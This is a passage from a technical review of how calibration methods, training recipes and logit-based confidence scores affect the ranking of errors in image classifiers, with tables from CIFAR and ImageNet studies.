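This saving removes part of the benefit, because the extra networks cannot catch the first network's most confident errors. In the two-class example above, the first network gave the wrong class 0.95, and only the other two networks could reveal the error. A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would accept that prediction without running them. The extra networks can still raise coverage by increasing confidence in correct predictions that the first network scored below the threshold, and they can correct some of its errors there.

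## Training experiments: calibration methods that worsen error ranking

Neural networks tend to be more confident than they are accurate, and several popular training methods correct this by lowering their confidence. In controlled experiments, the corrected scores are usually worse or no better for filtering predictions, because calibration concerns the values of the scores, while filtering depends only on their order.

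Poor calibration does not necessarily worsen error ranking. When Bernhardt and colleagues simulated overconfidence, the ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.45 but the failure AUROC stayed at 0.82. Testing whether correcting poor calibration can worsen the ranking requires experiments on real networks.

### Four calibration methods on three networks

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, ran such experiments, and Zhu and colleagues extended them in 2024. They trained three image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, with three runs per setting, and used the MSP as the confidence score throughout. Besides ordinary training with the log-loss, they tried four methods that earlier work had shown to improve calibration:

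- Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.
- Label smoothing replaces the label "100% cat" by a softer one. Here the correct class got 0.95 and the other classes shared 0.05.
- Focal loss multiplies the log-loss by $(1-p)^3$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. At $p = 0.9$ the factor is 0.001, so easy examples hardly count.
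- The L1 penalty adds 0.01 times the sum of the logits' absolute values to the loss, which keeps the logits small.

The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.52 | 4.76 | 5.66 | 89.05 | 46.84 | 66.11 |
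| Mixup | 16.27 | 5.30 | 9.55 | 87.39 | 46.91 | 63.76 |
| Label smoothing | 25.89 | 17.24 | 20.31 | 110.60 | 55.35 | 71.37 |
| Focal loss | 9.89 | 5.65 | 6.70 | 89.70 | 49.34 | 69.83 |
| L1 penalty | 13.13 | 6.14 | 13.45 | 122.37 | 57.18 | 81.66 |

Label smoothing and the L1 penalty made the AURC worse in all six tests. Label smoothing more than tripled the AURC on two of the CIFAR-10 networks. The drop in accuracy explains little of this. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%, while the failure AUROC fell from 90.1% to 81.4%.

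Mixup raised the AURC on CIFAR-10 but lowered it for two of the networks on CIFAR-100, most clearly for DenseNet. DenseNet's gain came from better classification, since its accuracy rose by about one percentage point while its failure AUROC stayed at about 86%. Focal loss nearly tied with ordinary training on ResNet110 and was 5% to 19% worse on the other two networks.

In the 2022 experiments, ResNet110 with ordinary training had an AURC of 9.94 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 1.29 over three runs. The small difference between focal loss and ordinary training on this network could therefore be noise, but the damage from label smoothing is too large to be. Zhu and colleagues also found that label smoothing raised the AURC from 8.33 to 18.45 on ConvMixer, a newer convolutional design that works on image patches.

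On CIFAR-100, focal loss improved the calibration of ResNet110 and DenseNet but left their error ranking almost unchanged. ResNet110's ECE fell from 14.98% to 5.66%, while its failure AUROC went from 84.9% to 84.6%. DenseNet's ECE fell from 8.00% to 1.35%, and its failure AUROC went from 86.2% to 86.1%.

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing and mixup worsen error ranking mostly among the most confident predictions. When the threshold keeps 95% of ResNet110's correct predictions, it also accepts 43% of the errors after ordinary training, 46% after label smoothing and 41% after mixup. Although mixup does slightly better than ordinary training at that threshold, its AURC is 71% higher, and label smoothing's is 172% higher. AURC weights confident errors heavily, which Traub and colleagues criticized. Their metric, AUGRC, increases less, by 20% for mixup and 82% for label smoothing. A clinic that automates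 only its safest cases would notice the change, while one that withholds only its least certain cases might hardly notice it.

Zhu and colleagues report the same pattern on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. Their general description of calibration methods as harmful fits label smoothing and the L1 penalty better than focal loss. They tried only one strength of each method, in several cases the value recommended by earlier calibration work, so the table doesn't show whether a weaker setting would do less harm.

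### Calibration loss and grouping loss

An old result about strictly proper losses explains how calibration and ranking can come apart. Write $S$ for the network's output, $Y$ for the actual outcome and $Q$ for the true probabilities. Write $C$ for the average outcome among all inputs that receive the same output $S$. Each strictly proper loss has its own measure of mismatch $d$, which is the KL divergence for the log-loss and the squared distance for the Brier score. The expected mismatch between output and outcome then splits into three parts:

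$$\mathbb{E}[d(S,Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(S,C)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(C,Q)]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(Q,Y)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The calibration part is large when confidence differs from the observed success rate, and the grouping part is large when inputs with different true probabilities receive the same confidence. The irreducible part depends only on the data.

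Suppose half of a classifier's inputs are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct label, and half are hard, with a 70% chance. Classifier A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8. Classifier B gives 0.99 to the easy inputs and 0.90 to the hard ones. The losses below are squared errors.

| | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total | ECE | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
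| Classifier A | 0 | 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Classifier B | 0.024 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.174 | 0.145 | 0.66 |

Classifier A has perfect calibration and the better total, but its confidence is no higher on easy inputs than on hard ones. Classifier B is overconfident on every input but ranks its predictions as well as this information allows. Training that moves a network from B towards A would improve its ECE but worsen its ranking.

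Zhu and colleagues argue that mixup, label smoothing, focal loss and the L1 penalty worsen error ranking. All four lower confidence across the whole training set, which erases information about which examples are hard. In the paper's plots for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the average confidence of correct predictions falls closer to that of errors.

Their evidence for a larger grouping loss is indirect. They compare how many correct and wrong predictions have a confidence near 0.95 with and without label smoothing. But even with zero grouping loss, one in twenty predictions at 0.95 confidence should be wrong, so a mixture of the two is normal. Measuring the grouping loss would require the true probabilities, which are unknown for photographs. The drop in failure AUROC is firmer evidence.

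A low grouping loss also doesn't guarantee a good ranking. A classifier that gave a confidence of 0.7 to the easy inputs and 0.9 to the hard ones would have no grouping loss, because it keeps the groups apart, but it would rank them in reverse.

### What label smoothing does to the logits

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a segmentation network on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. For each network and task, they varied only the smoothing strength $\alpha$, the share of the label that label smoothing spreads evenly over all classes. They left out mixup and similar methods that alter the labels.

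Stronger smoothing worsened the ranking of errors on every task. On ImageNet, the smoothed networks made slightly fewer errors than the ordinary network when they kept most predictions, but fell behind it as coverage shrank. A user who wanted an error rate of 1% among the accepted predictions would have had to reject nearly everything. In one street scene, both segmentation networks labelled part of a pavement as road, but only the smoothed network was highly confident in that label.

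Smaller experiments on CIFAR-100 (with a DenseNet), film reviews and two tables of customer data showed the same trend. The effect was weaker on the tables, though Xia and colleagues caution that those classifiers made few errors from which to estimate it. They used an unusually strong $\alpha$ of 0.6 for the reviews and the tables.

They then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not seen in training, and kept the most confident 10% of predictions.

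| Smoothing strength $\alpha$ | ResNet-50, errors on photographs | ResNet-50, errors on sketches | ResNet-50, error rate | Transformer, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

With smoothing at a strength of 0.1, the ResNet-50 accepted almost three times as many errors as without it, and most of the extra errors were on sketches. Smoothing raised the network's confidence on the images it classified worst, relative to its confidence on other images.

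Label smoothing should preserve the ranking of inputs by confidence, but only if the network fits all its inputs equally well. If the true class probabilities of an input are $Q$, label smoothing trains the network to predict $(1-\alpha)Q + \alpha/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This lowers every high probability by the same rule, so their order stays the same.

Xia and colleagues therefore looked at the training signal itself. The gradient of a loss with respect to a logit determines how far one training step pushes that logit up or down. Subtracting the gradient for the ordinary log-loss from the one for label smoothing leaves the extra push that smoothing adds. For the largest logit $v_{\max}$ it is

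$$\frac{\partial(\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}})}{\partial v_{\max}} = \alpha(1 - P_e) - \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $P_e$ is the true probability that the predicted label is wrong. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value pushes the logit down. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes. A prediction with a 5% chance of error gets a downward push of 0.095, and one with a 60% chance of error gets 0.040. Two predictions that start with the same MSP drift apart in the wrong direction, because the safer one loses more confidence.

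Measurements on test images agree with this. After label smoothing, the largest logit was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same MSP. After ordinary training, it was about the same for both.

The explanation seems to fit ImageNet better than CIFAR-10. Training uses actual labels rather than true probabilities, and with actual labels the formula gives every correctly classified training image the same push, $\alpha - \alpha/K$. Networks usually classify almost all CIFAR-10 training images correctly by the end of training, so the imbalance should be small there. Xia and colleagues suggest that a good fit explains the weaker effect on tabular customer data. Yet in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, AURC rose by a larger factor on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. Perhaps the imbalance worsens the ranking early in training, while the network still makes many mistakes.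 It may also be only one of several causes.

### Recovering the ranking after label smoothing

If the largest logit carries information about errors that the MSP lacks, a different score might recover the lost ranking. Xia and colleagues tested logit normalisation, a method by Cattelan and Silva that leaves the trained network as it is. It subtracts the mean logit from every logit and then scores the prediction by

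$$\frac{\max_k v_k}{\bigl(\sum_k |v_k|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}.$$

They chose $p$ from the whole numbers 1 to 8 by the AURC on validation images.

The softmax depends on the differences between logits, and this score depends on their ratios. Consider two outputs over ten classes, each with a mean logit of zero:

| Logits | MSP | Normalised score, $p = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 and eight of −0.75 | 0.830 | 0.994 |
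| 6, 4 and eight of −1.25 | 0.876 | 0.975 |

The top two logits differ by 2 in both rows, so the MSPs are similar. In the lower row, the second-largest logit is two thirds of the largest instead of half, so the normalised score drops and the order reverses. Normalisation lowers the rank of predictions whose largest logit is high relative to their MSP, and after label smoothing these are disproportionately errors.

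On ImageNet and Cityscapes, the repair brought the smoothed networks' error ranking close to that of the ordinary networks, and the smoothed ImageNet networks kept their slightly higher accuracy. It made little difference to the ordinary networks, whose largest logits add nothing useful to the MSP. This agreement between the measured logits and the effect of the repair is the best support for the explanation. The accompanying proof is weaker support because it concerns a constant added to all logits, which subtracting the mean would cancel. In practice, the shift that matters is in the few largest logits, as in the example above.

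LogitNorm, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, normalises logits to a constant length in the training loss. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, it worsened error ranking, raising the AURC of ResNet110 from 9.52 to 12.57 on CIFAR-10 and from 89 to 118 on CIFAR-100.

### Temperature scaling and the order of predictions

Temperature scaling calibrates a finished network by dividing all its logits by one constant $T$. If $d_j$ is the lead of the top logit over rival class $j$, the MSP becomes

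$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}.$$

With two classes there is a single lead $d$, and a larger lead gives a larger MSP at every temperature, so changing the temperature can't reorder the predictions. With three or more classes it can, because the sum can grow faster for one prediction than for another.

Take ten classes and two predictions, one with a single close rival and one with nine distant ones.

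| Temperature | MSP for logits 4, 3 and eight of −10 | MSP for logits 4 and nine of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.332 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.691 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.978 |

The order reverses at a temperature of about 0.91. At low temperatures, the MSP ranks predictions almost entirely by the top logit's lead over the second-highest logit. At high temperatures, it ranks them by the top logit's average lead over all the classes. The better order is whichever is closer to the order of the true probabilities.

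Changes in confidence ranking caused by temperature scaling had little effect in practice. Zhu and colleagues first fitted the temperature on the test images, which gives the method an unfair advantage. Failure AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.24 points across six tests. When they fitted the temperature on validation images instead, failure AUROC fell in all six, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.9 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 losses are surprisingly large for a change of temperature alone, and holding out validation images may also have left fewer for training. Rabanser and Papernot, and Traub and colleagues, found next to no effect on the ranking.

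Newer calibrators can reorder predictions even with two classes, because they use a separate temperature for each input. Suppose one prediction has a logit lead of 2 and a temperature of 1, and another has a lead of 3 and a temperature of 2. Their scaled leads are 2 and 1.5, so the second prediction drops below the first in confidence.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared calibrators applied after training with methods that calibrate during training. They trained 420 models, some from scratch and some from large pretrained networks, on eight tasks, including mammograms, retina scans and camera-trap photographs. Before any calibration after training, models trained with both label smoothing and an entropy penalty were the best calibrated under shift. But calibrating during training brought no further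 benefit once they calibrated the finished network. The study did not measure error ranking. Still, calibrating after training seems preferable, because label smoothing can worsen the ranking and temperature scaling may provide the same calibration benefit.

*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) gives this some support. Its classifier compares features with learned class prototypes and uses only the log-loss and temperature scaling. It reached an ECE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10, against 0.044 to 0.102 for the alternatives. The classifier's accuracy of at most 86.4% is low for that dataset, so the comparison may not carry over to stronger networks.

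### Training that improves the ranking

Calibration and ranking can also improve together. Zhu and colleagues noticed that late in training, ResNet110's accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising while its failure AUROC fell, a pattern they call reliable overfitting. Stopping early would preserve the ranking but lower accuracy, so they looked for a way to keep both.

Their method, FMFP, combines two existing techniques to search for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely raise the training loss. They reasoned that a prediction that stays the same under such changes must have a wide margin over the alternatives, so a flat minimum should separate secure predictions from fragile ones.

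Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current weights $\theta$, moves a short distance $\rho$ uphill to $\theta + \rho\, g/\lVert g\rVert$, computes the gradient again there, and uses it to update the original weights. Each step therefore needs two gradient computations instead of one. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which SWAG builds on, averages weights from epoch 120 of 200 onwards in these experiments. Both methods produce a single network that needs one pass per prediction, and the confidence score is still the MSP.

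They compared these methods with two others, CRL and OpenMix, on ResNet110. CRL is a loss computed on pairs of training images. It penalises the network unless its confidence is higher for the image it has classified correctly more often so far, by at least the difference between the two images' success rates. OpenMix trains with additional images from unrelated classes and a "reject" class.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 failure AUROC | CIFAR-10 AURC × 1,000 | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 failure AUROC | CIFAR-100 AURC × 1,000 | CIFAR-100 ECE |
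|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 90.1% | 9.52 | 3.83% | 84.9% | 89.1 | 14.98% |
| CRL | 93.6% | 93.6% | 6.60 | 1.25% | 86.6% | 77.5 | 10.13% |
| OpenMix | 94.9% | 92.1% | 6.31 | 2.72% | 85.8% | 73.8 | 11.54% |
| SAM | 94.8% | 94.2% | 4.93 | 2.55% | 86.1% | 74.1 | 10.24% |
| SWA | 94.1% | 93.8% | 5.79 | 1.10% | 86.7% | 69.0 | 4.40% |
| FMFP | 94.4% | 94.1% | 5.33 | 0.45% | 87.4% | 67.1 | 2.30% |

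FMFP nearly halved the AURC on CIFAR-10 with almost no change in accuracy, so the gain came from better ranking. On CIFAR-100, the AUGRC calculated from the formula fell from 65 to 53, with about half of the drop due to better ranking and half to higher accuracy. SAM alone did better than FMFP on CIFAR-10 with this network, but FMFP did better with most of the other networks.

Zhu and colleagues support the method with a theorem that bounds a classifier's expected error by its training loss, a term for flatness and a constant. They conclude that flat minima lead to a classifier closer to the ideal one. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it bounds how often the classifier errs but doesn't constrain which inputs it is confident about, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

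On CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, FMFP raised ResNet110's failure AUROC from 79.9% to 85.2%, against 82.6% for CRL. CRL did not reliably help networks trained on unbalanced versions of CIFAR, where the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. This is probably because the network is unsure about rare classes even when it is right. When combined with a standard correction for rare classes, FMFP lowered the AURC on the unbalanced CIFAR-10 from 62 to 48.

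Detection of unknown classes did not improve in every case. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC of the MSP over six sets of unfamiliar images rose from 78.0% to 81.5% with WideResNet but fell from 76.8% to 71.3% with DenseNet.

FMFP also seemed far ahead of the Bayesian and learned alternatives on a VGG-16 network. Its AURC on CIFAR-10 was 6.31, against 12.66 for the MSP after ordinary training, 13.31 for MC dropout and 11.78 for ConfidNet. Zhu and colleagues took the last three figures from the ConfidNet work and did not retrain the networks. In FD-Shifts, the MSP of a similar VGG-13 network had an AURC of 5.62 on CIFAR-10 and 70.2 on CIFAR-100, slightly better than FMFP's 6.31 and 73.4. The architectures and test images differ a little, but a well-trained ordinary network evidently comes close to FMFP. Part of FMFP's lead on VGG-16 therefore reflects a weak baseline. The ResNet110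 comparison is a better measure of what flat minima contribute because every network had the same basic training recipe.

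## Surveys of pretrained classifiers: architecture and training against choice of score

The training experiments changed one ingredient at a time on a handful of networks. Surveys instead apply the same confidence score to hundreds of pretrained networks and compare how well it ranks errors on each. If the choice of network affects error ranking far more than the choice of score, users should focus on choosing the network.

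### One score on 523 networks

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, evaluated 523 classifiers from timm and torchvision, two public libraries of trained networks. Each classifier sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The set included about 60 Vision Transformers (ViTs), 56 XCiTs (a related transformer design), 50 EfficientNets and 33 ResNets.

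The confidence score for every network was the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The metrics were failure AUROC, AURC, calibration error and the largest coverage at which the kept predictions still reach a required accuracy, such as 99%.

Failure AUROC ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. At the top, one ViT was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% accurate at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, classifies about 86% of all the images correctly but did not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. Its error rate rose again at low coverage because its most confident predictions were wrong more often than slightly less confident ones.

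A smaller transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, classifies only about 74% of the images correctly but exceeds 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%. A user who needs 95% accuracy would therefore do better with this network, even though it makes far more mistakes overall.

EfficientNet-V2-XL nevertheless had the better AURC of the two, which is one reason Galil and colleagues preferred failure AUROC for comparing networks. They illustrate this with two programs that predict stock prices. Program A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction the same confidence. Program B is right 40% of the time but always gives its correct predictions higher confidence than its wrong ones, so an investor could follow its most confident 40% of predictions without error. A has a failure AUROC of 50% and B has 100%, but AURC favours A. Their AURC of 0.12 for B appears to be an error, since the formula for a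 perfect ranking at 40% accuracy gives 0.23, but A's 0.05 is better than either figure.

Ding and colleagues (2019) objected, as Jaeger and colleagues also did, that failure AUROC can rise when a classifier gets worse. Galil and colleagues reply that this is likely only in artificial examples. Across their 523 networks, the rank correlation between failure AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the network with the best failure AUROC had the fourth-best accuracy. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because failure AUROC and accuracy were strongly correlated within some families but in opposite directions, with correlations of 0.84 for one group of 31 ViTs and −0.70 for 15 EfficientNet-V2 networks.

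### Training recipes behind the good rankings

Galil and colleagues isolated the effect of each training method by comparing pairs of networks that differed only in that method. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network, improved failure AUROC and calibration the most. It almost always helped, even when the teacher ranked its own errors much worse than the student did. Networks that their developers had pruned (cut down to fewer weights) and distilled from the unpruned original also outperformed that original, whereas pruning alone brought no improvement.

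Galil and colleagues leave open why distillation helps. Distillation and label smoothing both replace hard labels with softer ones, but label smoothing harms the ranking. One possible reason is that label smoothing softens every label equally, while a teacher's labels are softer for images it classifies less confidently, which gives the student information about which images are difficult.

Pretraining helped the ranking much less. Networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K had a slightly lower failure AUROC than their counterparts without pretraining, though in eight pairs of ViTs pretraining raised it by only 0.16 points. Plex L, a modified ViT pretrained on four billion images with the explicit goal of reliable uncertainty, reached a failure AUROC of 87.7%. Eighteen ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better, the best being ViT-L/16-384 at 88.5%.

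Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) covered 484 networks in the first version of the survey, *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, and called ViT by far the best architecture for uncertainty estimation. The 2023 version limits the claim to a subset of ViTs, because ViTs trained with other recipes had an ordinary ranking. The table compares seven recipes. DeiT and DeiT3 train ViTs on heavily altered images.

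| ViT recipe | Pretraining | Batch size | Dropout | CutMix | Label smoothing | Error ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | ImageNet-21K | 4,096 | yes | no | 0.1 | excellent |
| Revised original recipe | ImageNet-21K | 4,096 | yes | no | 0.1 | excellent |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | none | 4,096 | yes | no | 0.1 | excellent |
| DeiT | none | 1,024 | no | yes | 0.1 | ordinary |
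| DeiT3 | none | 2,048 | no | yes | none | ordinary |
| DeiT3 with pretraining | ImageNet-21K | 2,048 | no | yes | 0.1 | ordinary |
| torchvision | none | 512 | no | yes | 0.11 | ordinary |

Galil and colleagues rule out pretraining, the optimiser and label smoothing as explanations because each appears in both groups of models. The only remaining candidate they name is batch size, and they doubt that it could explain such a large gap.

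Galil and colleagues' table shows two more features that could explain the difference between recipes. All three successful recipes use dropout and none uses CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and blends the two labels in proportion. The other four use CutMix but not dropout. Galil and colleagues dismiss elaborate image alteration because the best ViTs did without it, but alteration that is unnecessary for a good ranking could still harm it. CutMix blends labels much as mixup does, and mixup worsened the ranking in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. SAM improved the ranking in those experiments, consistent with its place among the successful recipes here. Because three features divide the seven recipes identically, the table cannot show which one matters.

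### MC dropout and temperature scaling in the survey

Galil and colleagues tested MC dropout with 30 forward passes on 11 networks from the VGG and MobileNet families. Failure AUROC fell in every case, by 0.7 to 2.3 points, while accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. FD-Shifts gave the opposite result for convolutional networks, where dropout averaging raised failure AUROC on all six ordinary test sets.

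Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of score. Jaeger and colleagues compared the MSP of one pass with the MSP of the averaged output. Galil and colleagues compared the MSP of one pass with the entropy of the averaged output, changing both the score and the averaging. Using entropy lowers failure-detection performance on ImageNet even without averaging. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) computed both scores from a single pass, and a VGG-16 had a failure AUROC of 86.6% with the MSP and 85.6% with entropy. The same network lost 1.7 points with MC dropout in Galil and colleagues' test, so more than half of the apparent harm from dropout on this network may come from replacing the MSP with entropy.

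Temperature scaling improved failure AUROC for most networks in the survey. Galil and colleagues fitted each network's temperature by minimizing log-loss on 5,000 validation images and tested on the other 45,000. The networks that improved tended to have temperatures below 1, which sharpen the probabilities, while networks with temperatures above 1 more often got worse.

This helps explain why Rabanser and Papernot, and Traub and colleagues, saw almost no effect from temperature scaling, and why Zhu and colleagues saw small losses. The networks in such experiments are usually overconfident, so calibrating them requires a temperature above 1. The large gains occur in underconfident networks, of which the ImageNet libraries contain many.

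### Repairing a broken ranking without retraining

Cattelan and Silva asked whether networks like EfficientNet-V2-XL lack information about their errors or whether the softmax output represents that information badly. They used 84 ImageNet classifiers, including all those in torchvision and some that Galil and colleagues had singled out. They tuned alternative scores on 5,000 validation images, tested them on 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits.

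All the alternatives use only the logits. The most successful was logit normalisation, the $p$-norm method that Xia and colleagues later applied to networks trained with label smoothing. The table gives the failure AUROC of several scores on the worst-ranking network and on an older one.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 63.5% | 78.8% |
| Entropy | 68.9% | 85.6% |
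| DOCTOR score | 76.7% | 86.5% |
| MSP | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| MSP, temperature fitted by log-loss | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| MSP, temperature fitted by AURC | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Lead of the largest logit over the second | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Normalised maximum logit | 87.4% | 85.5% |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalisation added ten points and moved the network from the bottom of the survey to well above the median. The network then reached 98% accuracy at 55.3% coverage, whereas before it could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. ViT-L/16-384 reaches 98% accuracy at 61.9% coverage without normalisation, so the headline gap between the two networks shrinks to less than seven points of coverage. On VGG-16, normalisation reduced performance by one point, and no method noticeably improved on the MSP.

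To compare networks of different accuracy, Cattelan and Silva rescaled AURC so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{(1-\text{acc}) - \text{AURC}^*},$$

where $\text{AURC}^*$ is the lowest AURC possible with the same errors. In the running example of five predictions, AURC is 0.297, the lowest possible value is 0.13 and the error rate is 0.4, so the normalised value is 0.62. Subtracting the lowest value without rescaling, as excess AURC does, still favours accurate networks. Galil and colleagues show this with two classifiers whose scores carry no information at all. At 20% and 80% accuracy, their excess AURCs are 0.318 and 0.178, although both rank their errors equally badly. Both have a normalised value of 1.

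By this measure, 58 of the 84 networks (69%) improved by more than 0.01 over the maximum softmax probability (MSP). EfficientNet-V2-XL went from 0.440 to 0.169. For the other 26 networks, the MSP was already as good as any score computed from the logits.

Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose $p$ almost optimally, and fixing $p$ at 5 gave nearly the same average gain as tuning it (0.0681 against 0.0686). With $p = 2$, the ordinary Euclidean length, the gain was only 0.015. These averages count the gain as zero for any network that a method makes worse, assuming that a user who saw no gain on validation images would go back to the MSP. This check is necessary, as VGG-16 shows.

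### Why the MSP fails on some networks

Cattelan and Silva found that networks with many predictions with confidence above 0.999 usually had a good MSP ranking, and that the networks whose ranking needed improvement were underconfident. They had expected the opposite, that normalisation would help by reducing overconfidence.

With 1,000 classes, underconfidence can come from hundreds of implausible classes that each receive a little probability. For example, if the top logit leads the second by 5 and each of the other 998 by 7, the softmax confidence is about 0.52. If it leads the second by only 3 but each of the others by 12, the confidence is about 0.95.

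| Prediction | MSP at temperature 1 | MSP at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leads of 5 and 7 | 0.522 | 0.9991 |
| Leads of 3 and 12 | 0.947 | 0.9975 |

At temperature 1, the 998 remote classes take 47% of the probability in the first row and lower its MSP sharply, although its closest rival is weaker than the one in the second row. If training has given remote classes too much probability, the first prediction is the safer one, and a low temperature ranks it above the second by making the MSP depend mainly on the closest rival. Normalisation with a large $p$ has a similar effect because raising the logits to a high power leaves only the largest with any influence on the norm.

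This problem occurs in practice. In EfficientNet-B3, Cattelan and Silva found that the softmax denominator terms for the 100th most likely class and all less likely classes summed to about twice the term for the second most likely class. After normalisation, this ratio fell to 0.024.

They suspected that training with soft labels, such as label smoothing and mixup, was the cause, but had not confirmed it. Xia and colleagues later found that label smoothing pushes down the largest logit more when a prediction is likely to be correct, which supports the suspicion. The pattern across networks also fits a cause in the training recipe. In the ResNet family, the 18- and 34-layer versions needed no repair, while the 50-, 101- and 152-layer versions did.

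The clearest case is a pair of ViT-B/32 models. With the MSP, the one its makers trained with SAM had a normalised AURC of 0.169, and the torchvision version, whose recipe includes CutMix, had 0.228. The repair, which computes confidence from the logits differently, lowered the torchvision version's score to 0.172, so the advantage of the better training recipe almost disappeared.

### Does the network matter more than the score?

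With the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score, the best and worst of the 523 networks differ by 11 points of failure AUROC. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the best logit score beats the MSP by ten points. For ranking alone, the choice of score can therefore matter about as much as the choice of network, but only for networks whose MSP ranks failures poorly. For VGG-16, the choice hardly matters among the good scores. The worst score for that network is the maximum logit, at 78.8%.

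Logit normalisation also shrinks the differences between networks. Across the 84 networks Cattelan and Silva tested, the normalised AURC ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 with the MSP, and from about 0.15 to 0.23 when they used logit normalisation where it helped and the MSP elsewhere.

| Network | Accuracy | AURC × 1,000, MSP | AURC × 1,000, normalised maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 82.8% | 81.3 | 41.1 |
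| RegNetY-8GF | 82.8% | 52.1 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 75.0 | 48.5 |
| RegNetY-1.6GF | 80.9% | 64.8 | 48.6 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 69.7 | 33.6 |
| EfficientNet-V2-L | 85.8% | 43.2 | 31.7 |

After the repair, the rank correlation between AURC and accuracy was close to 1, so a user could choose the most accurate network and expect it to be the best selective classifier too. Part of this correlation is built in, because AURC depends on accuracy. The narrower range of the normalised AURC is better evidence that the ranking differences had mostly disappeared. More accurate networks also had somewhat better normalised AURC.

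The choice of network still matters more for the system as a whole than the choice of score, because networks differ in accuracy. Normalisation roughly halved the AURC of the worst-affected networks, whereas the AURC with the MSP drops from 184 for AlexNet (56.5% accuracy) to 24 for RegNetY-128GF (88.2%), a factor of more than seven. RegNetY-128GF is a convolutional network, and its AURC is lower than that of ViT-L/16-384 (26), which had the best failure AUROC in the earlier survey.

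Normalisation still helped when the test images changed. Cattelan and Silva tuned $p$ on ordinary ImageNet images, then measured coverage on shifted ones, meaning the share of predictions a ResNet-50 could keep while matching its 80.8% accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, normalisation raised coverage from 76.2% with the MSP to 78.7%. On images corrupted at the second of five strengths, it raised coverage from 52.3% to 58.6%. All the networks ranked their errors worse under shift, by about as much as expected from the drop in accuracy.

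### The ViT and the CNN in FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues report that their pretrained ViT had a better AURC than their convolutional network (CNN) on every dataset except iWildCam. They attribute the gain to higher accuracy and describe the ranking quality as on par. The table's figures come from their test of numerical precision, which used some networks that were not in the main benchmark.

| Dataset | CNN accuracy | ViT accuracy | CNN failure AUROC, MSP | ViT failure AUROC, MSP |
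|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 76.0% | 62.1% | 87.5% | 80.4% |
| BREEDS | 90.7% | 97.9% | 92.2% | 94.4% |
| CAMELYON | 94.0% | 98.0% | 89.2% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 91.6% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 98.8% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
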